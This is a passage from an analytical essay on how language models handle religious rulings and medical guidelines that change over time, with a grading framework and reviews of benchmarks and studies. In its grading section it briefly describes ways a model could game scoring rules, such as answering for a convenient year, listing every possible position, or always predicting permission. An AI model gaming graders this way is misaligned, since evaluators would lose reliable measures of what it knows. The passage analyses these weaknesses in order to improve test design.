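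The paper starts with a mathematical model in which a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. An adviser, who stands for the language model, combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result. Each person then averages the announcement with her own measurements, giving more weight to whichever seems more certain.

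The announcement already reflects people's earlier beliefs, but they treat the adviser as an independent source and so count their own evidence twice. The adviser then collects this inflated confidence and announces it again.

Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. With N − 1 people, the outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the factor by which old confidence grows on each trip from the people to the adviser and back.

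Old confidence grows on every trip if the number of people times the two weights is more than 1, and fades if it is less. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so old confidence quadruples on every trip. New measurements add weight much more slowly, so the errors from the first few rounds are never corrected, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old confidence fades and the group finds the right number.

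A chatbot with millions of users isn't necessarily far over the line. Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each voice less as a group grows, so a large N doesn't guarantee a large product. People can also check facts elsewhere.

A simulation came next, with a small OpenAI model playing both the adviser and 100 people whose opinions came from a Reddit debate forum. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Opinions on her started in two camps and had gathered close to one extreme after 200 rounds. The other three topics also ended near an extreme. This isn't very surprising, because the adviser had only the group's opinions to go on and nobody brought in new evidence.

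The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models over a year. Software arranged the concepts in them into a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The researchers used the tree to score how varied people's messages were, from 0 if every concept was the same to 1 if all were unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

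If newer models narrow what people think about, variety should turn downward when the site switches to a newer version. The main measure turned downward at all three switches the researchers could study, though other measures were less clear for one of them. Over the whole year, variety in these moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between them. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant.

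Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The evidence is even weaker for religious rulings, because the study didn't look at jurists. Its score also measures the variety of what people write about, and people can disagree completely about the same few topics.

A council's opinion would freeze in this way only if its jurists took their views from models, or from people who had. At present the institutions resist this. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots to issue fatwas, and that the fiqh academy in Jeddah wants qualified scholars to vet anything AI produces on religious matters.

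The mathematics also suggests a remedy. The damage comes from mistaking a repeated opinion for a new one, so a grader can make double counting less likely by requiring answers to state who held an opinion and when. For example, "Organ donation is allowed" sounds like another opinion in favour, while "The Jeddah academy allowed it in 1988" lets the reader recognise an earlier ruling.

Opinion could also freeze in a way that this remedy doesn't prevent. According to the European Council, ordinary Muslims' questions had prompted the rethink on mortgages. If those people had asked a chatbot and accepted its accurate report of the ban, the muftis might have received fewer letters and felt less need to reconsider. This is a guess, but it could happen even if no jurist consulted a model. The model could partly address the problem by adding that a mufti can consider the person's own case.

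### Four other ways to mark

**Opinion at the question date.** The grader checks whether the answer accurately reports opinion at the date the question asks about, as in the prayer-mat example. If that date is the day of marking, this rule gives the same result as present opinion, so the arguments for present opinion support it too. Where the two rules differ, the question date is the better one to use, as it gives the right result for the son asking about 1980.

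This rule rewards answers that account for when rulings changed. If the question gives no date, a model can game the rule by answering for a year on which it is accurate. So the question has to specify the date, and the grader has to reject answers about other years, even accurate ones.

Answers can be graded against the range of positions, in which case a full answer must include who allows the act, who forbids it and on what conditions. This suits organ donation much better than a single verdict, and it rewards a model for identifying the people who hold each position as well as the rulings.

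A model can score well under this rule by listing every possible position. Receiving an organ, donating while alive and donating after death can each be allowed or forbidden, which makes eight combinations. A model that listed all eight and wrote "some scholars hold" before each would cover most of the real positions without knowing what any jurist has ruled. The grader can prevent this by giving a mark for each position attributed to the right scholar or council and taking one off for each wrong attribution. Even with this scoring, a list can make a lone mufti look as important as a national council.

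The grader can judge **the quality of the reasoning** by asking whether the argument was sound, given what people knew at the question date. This is the only rule that would properly reward the mufti of 1958. It also suits a new device that no one has ruled on yet.

But somebody has to judge the argument by the school's own methods, and fluent writing can hide ignorance. In tests by Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 76% of the easiest questions correctly. It scored 54% on a middle group about details such as the exact conditions of a contract, and 65% on a supposedly harder group about the reasons behind rules. The researchers think models do better on the harder group than the middle one because they can argue from general principles without recalling the text. If so, a grader who marked only the argument would often reward a model that couldn't state the law it was arguing about.

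Ijtihad literally means striving to the utmost of one's ability, and Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Sacred or Synthetic?* that only humans may be capable of such striving. A grader can set this doubt aside because she is marking the argument, not the effort behind it.

A grader could reward the answer that the framework later adopts. The person who argued from necessity in 1980 would then get a good mark, but the grader could not give it until 1986.

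A model could score well under this rule by predicting permission every time, without knowing any law, because opinion on the loudspeaker, photography and organ donation mostly moved from forbidding towards allowing. A forecast of permission might also help to bring it about, if jurists read the forecast and feel safer giving permission. And the woman with the donor form would learn what her council may allow in ten years, which doesn't tell her what she may do today.

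### A kidney pledge under five rules

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that in 1975 a council forbade Muslims to pledge their kidneys, and in 1988 it allowed them to. In 1980 two of its jurists, Hasan and Yusuf, disagreed with the ban. In 2026 only one, Karim, still supports the ban. Medical reports in 1980 gave conflicting success rates for transplants, but by 2026 there is good evidence of how often they work.

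In 2026 a grader marks four answers to the question "May a Muslim who follows this council pledge her kidneys?" She marks each one twice, once as an answer about 1980 and once about 2026.

- **Bare yes:** "Allowed."
- **Bare no:** "Forbidden."
- **Report:** "The council forbids it, but Hasan and Yusuf would allow it."
- **Argument:** "Allowed, because transplants usually work and saving a life matters more than leaving a body whole."

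A grader can score an answer on the spread of positions by giving one mark for stating the council's verdict and another for naming those who disagree. To grade against future opinion, the grader uses the council's verdict ten years after the question date.

| Rule | Question about | Bare yes | Bare no | Report | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present opinion | 1980 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Present opinion | 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
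| Opinion at the question date | 1980 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Opinion at the question date | 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spread with holders | 1980 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Spread with holders | 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality of reasoning | 1980 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality of reasoning | 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Future opinion | 1980 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Future opinion | 2026 | Not until 2036 | Not until 2036 | Not until 2036 | Not until 2036 |

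The report describes 1980 best, but a grader using present opinion gives it no marks. If the grader uses opinion at the date of the question instead, the answers rank in exactly the opposite order for 2026 as for 1980. The argument gets only one mark for its reasoning about 1980 because nobody could be confident then that transplants usually worked.

Grading against present opinion, opinion at the question date or future opinion gives a bare yes the same mark as a yes backed by an argument, so none of these standards can separate a lucky guess from careful thought. Grading the reasoning does, but it gives no marks to an accurate report without an argument. Adding the marks together would hide these differences. It makes more sense to grade the verdict against opinion at the question date, require the answer to name those who disagree where opinion is divided, and grade the reasoning separately.

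A model could also answer, "The council forbade it from 1975 to 1988 and has allowed it since, though Karim still objects." Graded against opinion at the question date, this answer would get full marks for both years. But it would lose a mark for the spread of opinion in 1980 because it leaves out Hasan and Yusuf.

### What three existing tests measure

Researchers have published several tests of how well models know Islamic law, and three of them show how testers deal with disagreement in practice. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested, so the scores are better evidence about the tests than about today's best systems.

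Atif and colleagues built FiqhQA, a test of 120 questions, mostly about worship. Each question has an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in Arabic and in English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Hanafi and Maliki answers are no, on the grounds that Muhammad's prayer for an absent ruler was a privilege only he had. The Shafi'i and Hanbali answers are yes, on the grounds that nothing shows the privilege was his alone. A model therefore has to give the answer of the named school.

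The answers come from an encyclopedia of Islamic law that Kuwait's religious affairs ministry produced over several decades. Atif and colleagues chose the established positions of the schools of law rather than fatwas, which depend more on circumstances. This makes the answer key more stable but leaves out most of the rulings that change.

GPT-4o did best, with 46% of its English answers fully correct and 28% of its Arabic ones. In English it scored 56% for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki, perhaps because the web has more Hanafi material. GPT-4o also drafted the questions and answers from the encyclopedia and graded the models' answers. People checked its drafts and a sample of its grades, but using the same model in all three roles makes its lead less convincing.

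The marking scheme can also lower the score of a good answer. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may drop from fully to partly correct because it adds relevant information the question didn't ask for. An answer that gave the school's view and then mentioned a respectable minority view could lose marks this way.

They also tested whether models would admit ignorance by warning them that wrong answers could do great harm and telling them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then refused about 90% of the 48 Arabic questions and got nearly all of the remaining five or so right. GPT-4o refused none of the English questions and got roughly 45% wrong. Caution is valuable, but a grader who counted only errors would give the top rank to a model that answers almost nothing.

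For a new device, "the school hasn't ruled yet" can be the correct answer, and it is different from "I don't know what the school holds." FiqhQA doesn't test whether a model can distinguish the two, because every question in it has an established answer. Atif and colleagues consider wholly new questions, which call for ijtihad, a greater challenge that may be beyond current language models.

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to disagreement. It has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, 4,000 of them about law. The legal questions all come from one book, Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools. Several models extracted the book's rulings and wrote the questions, and a professor at al-Azhar University in Cairo approved 207 of the 213 he reviewed.

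In 3,200 of the legal questions, the model must pick the one right answer from four. Gemini 3 Flash did best on these, with 89.1%. GPT-4o scored 78.5%, far above its 28% on the Arabic half of FiqhQA. The questions differ, but the format probably explains much of the gap, because recognising the right answer is easier than writing it and guessing alone would score 25%.

In the remaining 800 questions, all four answers count as right, one for each school. For example, may a woman who has been married before marry again without a guardian? The marriage is valid in the Hanafi answer but not in the other three. The researchers use the choices to see which school a model favours when nobody names one.

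GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, but Abdelaal and colleagues found a significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5 after correcting for the number of models tested. These results are hard to reconcile. If the percentage covers all 800 questions, GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer about 285 times where chance would give 200, and that difference should easily have been significant even after the correction.

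These questions accept the spread of positions, but they don't reward a model for knowing it, because the model can pick only one letter. Testing that knowledge would mean asking which schools require a guardian, and the main questions include some comparisons of that kind. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one encyclopedia limits their coverage of minority opinions within schools and of contemporary ijtihad. Their warning that the results may become outdated refers to changes in the models, not in the rulings.

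IslamicLegalBench has the widest range of sources. Elmahjub and colleagues drew its 718 items from 38 legal texts, which span seven schools and more than 1,200 years. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.65%, when given a few worked examples. About a fifth of its answers in that setting still contained material that the researchers classed as invented or false.

Most of the items test knowledge of books. The largest group, 267 items, tests whether a model knows if a particular book discusses a particular concept. Only 12 require a model to apply a rule to new facts, such as whether someone may sell a car that he plans to buy next week. GPT-5 answered nine of the 12 correctly without worked examples and six with them. Twelve questions are too few to show whether a model can reason about anything new. The researchers also graded only the final answer, because they had no reference chains of reasoning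 to compare with.

None of the three tests includes a task on what a school or council held in a given year. IslamicLegalBench comes closest, with questions about when a book was written. Some contain a false date. For example, a question about how the twelfth-century jurist al-Kasani deals with modern legal problems places him in the twentieth century. Of all 51 questions with a false premise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% when given worked examples, while the weakest model accepted 86%.

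Elmahjub and colleagues mention classical rulings that a later consensus has replaced, and they accept that some questions have different right answers in different periods. They also recorded the school and historical period of each of the 271 source passages behind their items. A tester could use those records to ask what a school's jurists held in a particular century, but testing a ruling that changed between 1973 and 1986 would require much more precise dates.

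## How language models handle expert guidance that has been replaced

No published study seems to have tested language models on religious rulings that a jurist or council later reversed. The closest test is a sample question in *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition. The model must say how much weight al-Shafi'i's later doctrine gives to a companion of Muhammad in matters of pure devotion. One wrong option dismisses the companion's report as part of al-Shafi'i's abandoned earlier doctrine. The question names the doctrine but gives no date, so a model could answer correctly without knowing when al-Shafi'i changed his mind.

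Other tests could penalize a model for knowing that a ruling has been reversed. In *SAHM* (2026), a test of Arabic financial and Islamic-law reasoning, a grader compares each answer with one stored fatwa. The grader gives four of the ten points for matching its central ruling and main justification, even if the mufti has since changed his mind. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that models with weak knowledge of Islamic law can't reliably tell authoritative rulings from superseded ones, but they didn't measure this.

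Medical guidelines are the best substitute for religious rulings in testing how language models handle replaced guidance. Medical societies publish them to tell doctors how to diagnose and treat a condition, and replace them every few years. A guideline has a date and a named publisher, and often cites the version it replaces. A tester can therefore work out what a society recommended in a given year much more easily than what most muftis ruled.

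### Asking for the older guideline

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called TempoMed-Bench in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They used a language model to sort more than 20,000 papers into 3,411 sequences of guidelines, with each sequence covering one organisation and one topic. Models then compared the versions, extracted recommendations that had changed and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

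One question describes a Korean woman with diabetes, a large waist and a body mass index of 24.2. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, she wasn't obese because the diagnosis required an index of 25 or more. She is obese under the 2024 guideline, which also takes waist size into account.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose the other two wrong answers a combined 2.9% of the time, so it chose the outdated one about ten times as often as each of these on average.

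The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated answer correct. Each model was only 25% to 54% as accurate on these historical questions as on the current ones. They also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two systems for searching the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni.

| Model | Search system | Correct on current guideline | Correct on older guideline |
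|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5's 79.7% here is higher than the 70.7% above, probably because the lower figure averages over versions of each question with reordered or relabelled options.

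Searching raised every score on the historical questions, and GPT-5 gained 14 points with ToolUniverse. Guan and colleagues call the gains from searching limited, which is fair for most of the results. Even with ToolUniverse, GPT-5 got nearly half the historical questions wrong, although each question named the document to look up. In one failure the researchers examined, the model found the right guideline, but a web search also returned other documents and the model gave the wrong answer.

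Part of the gap between scores on current and historical questions may come from how the models wrote the options. In a sample question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the 2023 answer includes formal risk analysis and routine updates, while the older answer recommends a "basic" electronic checklist. Someone who had read neither guideline would probably choose the 2023 answer because it sounds more careful. If many questions are like this, the current scores are too high and the historical scores too low.

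In another experiment, the researchers used guidelines with exactly two versions. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the latest guideline at the time supported the new recommendation, and whether it supported the old one. A model answering correctly would switch its answers in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases and switched in the wrong year in another 5.5%. These percentages would fit two and three cases out of 55.

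This sounds worse than it is, because each case requires 54 answers and the definitions suggest that one wrong answer can break the pattern. If so, a model with a 95% chance of getting each answer right would produce a perfect pattern only about 6% of the time.

The ideal pattern is also flawed because it requires the model to endorse the old recommendation in every year before the update, even though none of the outdated guidelines in the test is from before 2001. A model that cautiously answered "I don't know" when asked what the society recommended in 2000 would not match the pattern. A test on religious rulings would need to avoid requiring models to endorse a ruling for years before anyone had issued one.

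### Old verdicts in undated questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about medicine or religion don't give a year. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (*Facts Fade Fast*, 2025) tested language models on undated questions using reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses all the studies on a medical question and updates its conclusions. They found 512 questions on which the verdict had changed between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For example, in 2011 reviewers said that better trials were needed to find out whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little.

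Eight models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers. These percentages are weak evidence that the models had memorized old verdicts, because guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would give the outdated one about 33% of the time. Always answering "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, since that was the old verdict on 237 of the 512 questions.

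The study's evidence about training data is better. The developers of one model, OLMo 2, have published its training text, and Vladika and colleagues searched it for the titles of the reviews. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones because they had more time to spread across the web. The models' explanations also cited specific reviews, many of them a decade old. Old verdicts probably persist in models, but this study can't show how often.

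The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. This is more like a council ruling on something for the first time than like Shafi withdrawing his verdict that loudspeaker prayers are void.

Models may also agree with both the old advice and the new. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, paired 195 current recommendations with outdated versions that contradicted them, and built 4,290 patient scenarios from the pairs. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the outdated advice only 39.5% of the time, so it must often have accepted both. Because the researchers invented the outdated versions, the result shows that models readily agree with plausible medical advice, but it is weak evidence of whether they remember real guidance from the past. A model with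 this habit might tell one user that photography is forbidden and another that it is allowed, depending on how each phrased the question.

### Why models keep old answers but lose the dates

These results seem to conflict, because models that repeat outdated guidance should easily answer correctly when asked what the guidance was in 2015. The likely explanation is that a model can learn guidance without learning when it applied.

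Suppose a model's training text contains sixty passages stating that a prayer with a loudspeaker is valid and forty stating that it is void, and few of them give a year. The model will tend to answer "valid", even if the user asks what Shafi held in 1940, because the date in the question doesn't shift the answer enough. If the numbers were reversed, it would tend to answer "void", even if the user asked what he held at the end of his life. A single model can make both errors, because the more common answer in its training text will be the old one for some questions and the new one for others.

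GPT-5's scores give a rough check on this explanation. If it had ignored the year, it would have given the same answers to the historical questions as to the current ones. It chose the outdated answer on about 15% of the current questions, so it would have scored about 15% on the historical ones. It actually scored about 38%, so the year affected its answers, but much less than it should have.

The explanation also fits the models' results on recent guidelines. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping suddenly at the date the models' training data ends. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text.

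A study of Chinese court cases supports part of this explanation. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old law often still governs disputes about earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts and claims from a sample of 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, and asked which provisions of which version of the law applied. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, as the researchers weighted them, came from applying the new code where the old law governed.

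When researchers showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier statute, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. But they didn't apply this distinction when deciding cases. Even a weak hint about how laws apply over time raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 23.7% to 41.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1.4% to 11.3%, each at its highest reasoning setting. Similarly, a model might correctly state that Shafi changed his verdict, yet give only the later one when a user asks whether her grandfather's mufti would have accepted a prayer in 1940.

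### Updating an answer with the new text at hand

One possible remedy is to give the model the new ruling to read. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revised recommendations they built from TempoMed's guideline sequences. They gave each model the old recommendation with its year and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and asked it to update the recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether the answer recognised the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision.

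The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions and was clinically correct on 91.6%, but fully incorporated only 77.9%. So even when given the evidence, it left out or misstated something important in about a fifth of its answers.

The researchers report results by type of revision only for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It did worst on replacements, in which the new guideline gives substantially different advice on the same point. It recognised 94.5% of these but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of recommendations that the new guideline removed. However, there were only 73 replacements, and the differences across all twelve types could be due to chance (p = 0.068). These results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol also does worst on replacements.

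Two physicians checked 300 of the answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. Qwen3-4B repeated old advice in only 5.9% of its answers. More often, it left out a detail or condition, or got one wrong. It was less likely to incorporate a revision fully when the new recommendation was long.

This suggests that a model given Butt's fatwa on organ donation would probably detect that he allows donation after death but might well leave out his condition that nobody could restart the heart.

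Models repeated old advice more often when a guideline changed how strongly it recommended something (10.7%) than when it added something new (3.0%). Shafi similarly softened his verdict on using the loudspeaker. A model might therefore report his new verdict on validity correctly but still say he considered the loudspeaker unlawful.

Zeng and colleagues also explicitly told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence. The model then repeated outdated advice less often (4.3%, down from 5.9%) but fully incorporated the revisions only slightly more often (59.3%, up from 58.5%).

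A series of changes is probably even harder for models to handle. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Prior and colleagues in which models had to apply amendments to a statute and produce its current text. They got the text exactly right for 50% of single amendments but only 21% of chains of amendments. Singapore's Fatwa Committee has ruled on organ donation at least six times, so working out its current position from the separate rulings is a similar task.

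### Training on contrasting answers

Developers can also retrain a model on the new guidance. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-4B to judge whether current recommendations from American cancer guidelines were correct. Whenever it labeled one incorrect, they recorded the answer it gave instead and how the two differed. They then turned these contrasts into training exercises in four formats.

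The most successful format gave the model several patient cases with one shared list of possible answers, so it had to distinguish between similar recommendations. After this training, its accuracy on 1,992 cancer-staging cases rose from 57.6% to 64.8%. Short-answer, multiple-selection and fill-in-the-blank exercises raised it to between 61.5% and 62.7%.

The study doesn't show that training on old and new guidance together works better than training on the new guidance alone, because all four formats it compared included both. The "old" guidance was also whatever the model had wrongly preferred, which may never have appeared in any guideline. This matters for religious rulings because inventing a past fatwa is a worse mistake than repeating a real but outdated one.

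The researchers also tested the retrained models on MedGUIDE, an older medical test. The best training format raised the score from 63.1% to 82.1% on the liver cancer questions, where the guidance hadn't changed. The score fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on the lung cancer questions, where they consider the answer key largely outdated. They conclude that the old key penalises models for being up to date.

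That may be true for the small model, but GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same lung cancer questions. Both also did slightly better than the retrained model on current cancer staging. So a model can know the current guidance and still do well against the old key, and a low score on an old key doesn't prove that a model is up to date.

Combining methods may help more than using any one alone. Wu and colleagues measured how often models contradicted themselves about old and new advice. Giving Llama-3-8B current guidance to read raised this rate from 45% to 70%. Training it to prefer the current advice, without giving it the guidance, lowered the rate to 43%, and doing both lowered it to 26%.

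### Overruled court decisions

Court precedents resemble fatwas more closely than medical guidelines do, because a judge gives a reasoned answer to a particular case and later judges decide how to treat it. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision overruled the earlier one, as *Lawrence v. Texas* overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Given the later decision and asked which case it had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%.

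GPT-5 found the overruled case in 82.5% of decisions since 1954 but in only 35.3% of those from 1810 to 1881. The earlier period had only 17 case pairs, so its figure is rough. The researchers attribute the gap to old-fashioned legal language and citation styles. Models might have similar trouble with old fatwas, which often discuss a new device in the vocabulary of medieval law books.

The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 correctly answered yes 75.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 42.4% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models were always right when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the dates alone made clear that this was impossible.

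The models were given the later decision, so these experiments test reading rather than memory. The texts were also favourable, because they announced reversals more clearly than muftis usually do. Zhang and colleagues included only cases in which a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling an earlier decision, and left out precedents that the Court had merely narrowed or discredited.

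Finding reversals across a whole archive is harder. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool whose designers decided not to cover all case law, partly because the tool might return decisions that no longer stood. They call detecting overturned cases automatically an open research problem. Legal benchmarks often ignore dates too. *NitiBench+* (2026) reports that only 10 of 53 existing legal benchmarks date every item and that none grades a model on which version of the statute it uses. The test based on Chinese judgments does grade this.

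### Whether the results apply to religious rulings

Models will probably have at least as much trouble with the dates of religious rulings as with those of medical guidelines, because the texts contain fewer clues. Deoband's collections arrange fatwas by subject, and a later fatwa often doesn't mention the one it replaces. Developers can also remove clues by accident. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, prepared 151,890 fatwa answers for training and testing, and deleted fatwa numbers, links and phrases that sent the reader to other sources. The deletions make each answer easier to read on its own, but they also remove any pointer to a later fatwa.

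Missing dates also make it harder to help a model by giving it documents to read. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports that Ahmed and colleagues found outdated documents can make a model abandon a correct answer. Larger models did better when the researchers told them explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying. To give a model that information about withdrawn fatwas, someone would have to work out when each one stopped applying.

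Without dates, nobody can easily tell how much of a fatwa archive is out of date. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) examined an archive of answers to legal questions and found that a third of them cite a law no longer in force. The researchers could measure this because they had linked each citation to a dated version of the law.

The medical results apply less well where a replaced ruling still has followers. When a medical society replaces a guideline, graders can treat the old advice as an error. But many British Deobandis still follow Shafi's ban on organ transplants, so a model asked about Hanafi views should mention the ban. A grader using ChronoEvo's rules might mark that answer down for including old guidance.

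The medical tests also leave out many less clear-cut changes. Guan and colleagues, who built TempoMed-Bench, told the checking model to reject any pair in which the new recommendation added an eligibility condition that the old one didn't mention. This check would probably reject the change in Singapore's ruling on kidneys, because the condition of dire necessity was new. The tests also don't cover conditional rulings, like those on mortgages.

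Religious rulings are in some ways easier for language models to handle than medical guidelines. They usually change less often, so the answers to most questions don't depend on the date. Many can also be reduced to "allowed" or "forbidden", which is easier to remember than a dose or a treatment schedule.

Singapore's rulings on organ donation would be a good first set for testing models on religious guidance, because one committee issued them all and Muis has published most of them in order with their dates. A tester could ask what the committee held on kidney donation in 1980, in 1990 and today. She could then repeat the questions with Muis's booklet in the prompt, to find out whether the model makes mistakes in recalling the rulings or in reading them.

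## What to do with training labels when consensus shifts

Suppose a developer asks a model whether Singapore's Fatwa Committee lets Muslims pledge their kidneys, and the model answers that the committee forbids it. She finds the same answer in a training label copied from a 1980 handbook. She can change the label in a minute, but the old ruling may also appear in other training data, and if she misjudges what kind of error it is, her correction may add a new one.

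### Stale, wrong and one-sided labels

A stale label matched its framework when it was written but no longer does. In the notation used earlier, the label gives V(Q, F, w), which differs from V(Q, F, g), where w is the writing date and g is the grading date. The handbook's "forbidden" went stale in 1986, when the committee allowed transplants in dire necessity. The statement "In 1980 the committee forbade it" can't go stale, because it describes only the committee's position in 1980.

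Some labels were wrong from the start. "Shafi permits the loudspeaker in prayer" was never Muhammad Shafi's position, since he came to accept such a prayer as valid but still told people to avoid the device. The developer should correct every copy of this label, including dated ones. If a label was once correct but is now out of date, she should keep what it says about the past.

Other labels omit a disagreement. "The Hanafi school forbids organ donation" reflects Shafi's ban but leaves out the Hanafis who allow donation. Changing "forbids" to "allows" would leave out the Hanafis who forbid it.

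Preference data, in which annotators choose the better of two answers, can also hide disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that if the data are anonymous, no method can learn the behaviour that would serve all the users best. Knowing who chose what doesn't fully solve the problem. With more than three types of user, and under a standard statistical model of choice, any direct training method that reliably finds the best behaviour has to discard the pairs on which users disagree, which are the pairs that matter most for organ donation.

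To tell these faults apart, someone has to look beyond the label and find out what the framework's position was on the day the label was written, and whether anyone within the framework held a different view.

### Where an old verdict survives

The pretraining text may include the handbook and every web page that quotes it. Older documents have had longer to spread, as Vladika and colleagues found for medical reviews. The developer can drop the handbook from the next pretraining set, but she can't find every forum post that repeats it. Removing every copy would also leave the next model unable to report what the committee held in 1980. Adding dated accounts of both rulings would help more. Neither change will affect the current model until she trains it again.

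*DatedGPT* (2026) controls dates at this stage with separate models, each trained on text up to a stated year. A model that stops in 2024 could still answer with Singapore's 1973 ban instead of the 1986 permission, because both predate its cutoff. The method also needs correct dates. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that scanned print with a wrong date can give a model knowledge from after its cutoff. Fatwa collections can cause the opposite error, because a 1938 ruling in a book reprinted in 2005 can be mistaken for one from 2005.

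The old verdict may also remain in fine-tuning examples, which are questions paired with answers for the model to imitate. Correcting them changes what the model learns in the next round of training, though perhaps only for similarly worded questions. Wu and colleagues found that models did much worse on medical advice when it was part of a patient's story than when it was presented alone. A model that has learned the right answer to "May a Muslim in Singapore pledge her kidneys?" might still get it wrong when a woman describes her brother's kidney failure and asks what she may do.

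Preference data are harder to correct. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a preference pair records only which answer was preferred. Suppose the preferred answer was "forbidden", with reasons and a reference, and the rejected answer was a curt "allowed". If the developer swaps them, she trains the model to favor curt answers as well as the new verdict. It would be safer to write a new pair in which only the verdict differs.

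Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, show that style differences in preference pairs can make a model less accurate. They trained a model on facts that had changed over time, then built preference pairs from reference answers and the model's own replies. In 85% of the pairs, the rejected reply was correct and differed from the preferred one only in style. Standard preference training on these pairs taught the model to avoid many correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 73.8%.

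Many developers also use a reward model, a second model that learns from preference pairs how to score answers. Correcting the pairs doesn't change a reward model that has already learned from them. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) notes that a reward model typically labels the pairs in this kind of training, so an outdated one can label new pairs according to the old ruling. Retraining the main model may not help either if it uses the same reward signal, which *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes as a typical approach. The developer has to retrain the reward model and relabel the pairs that the old one labeled.

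Correcting the test set should come first, even though it changes only the model's grade and not the model itself. An outdated answer key can make every other repair look like a failure.

### How stale labels can reverse a ranking

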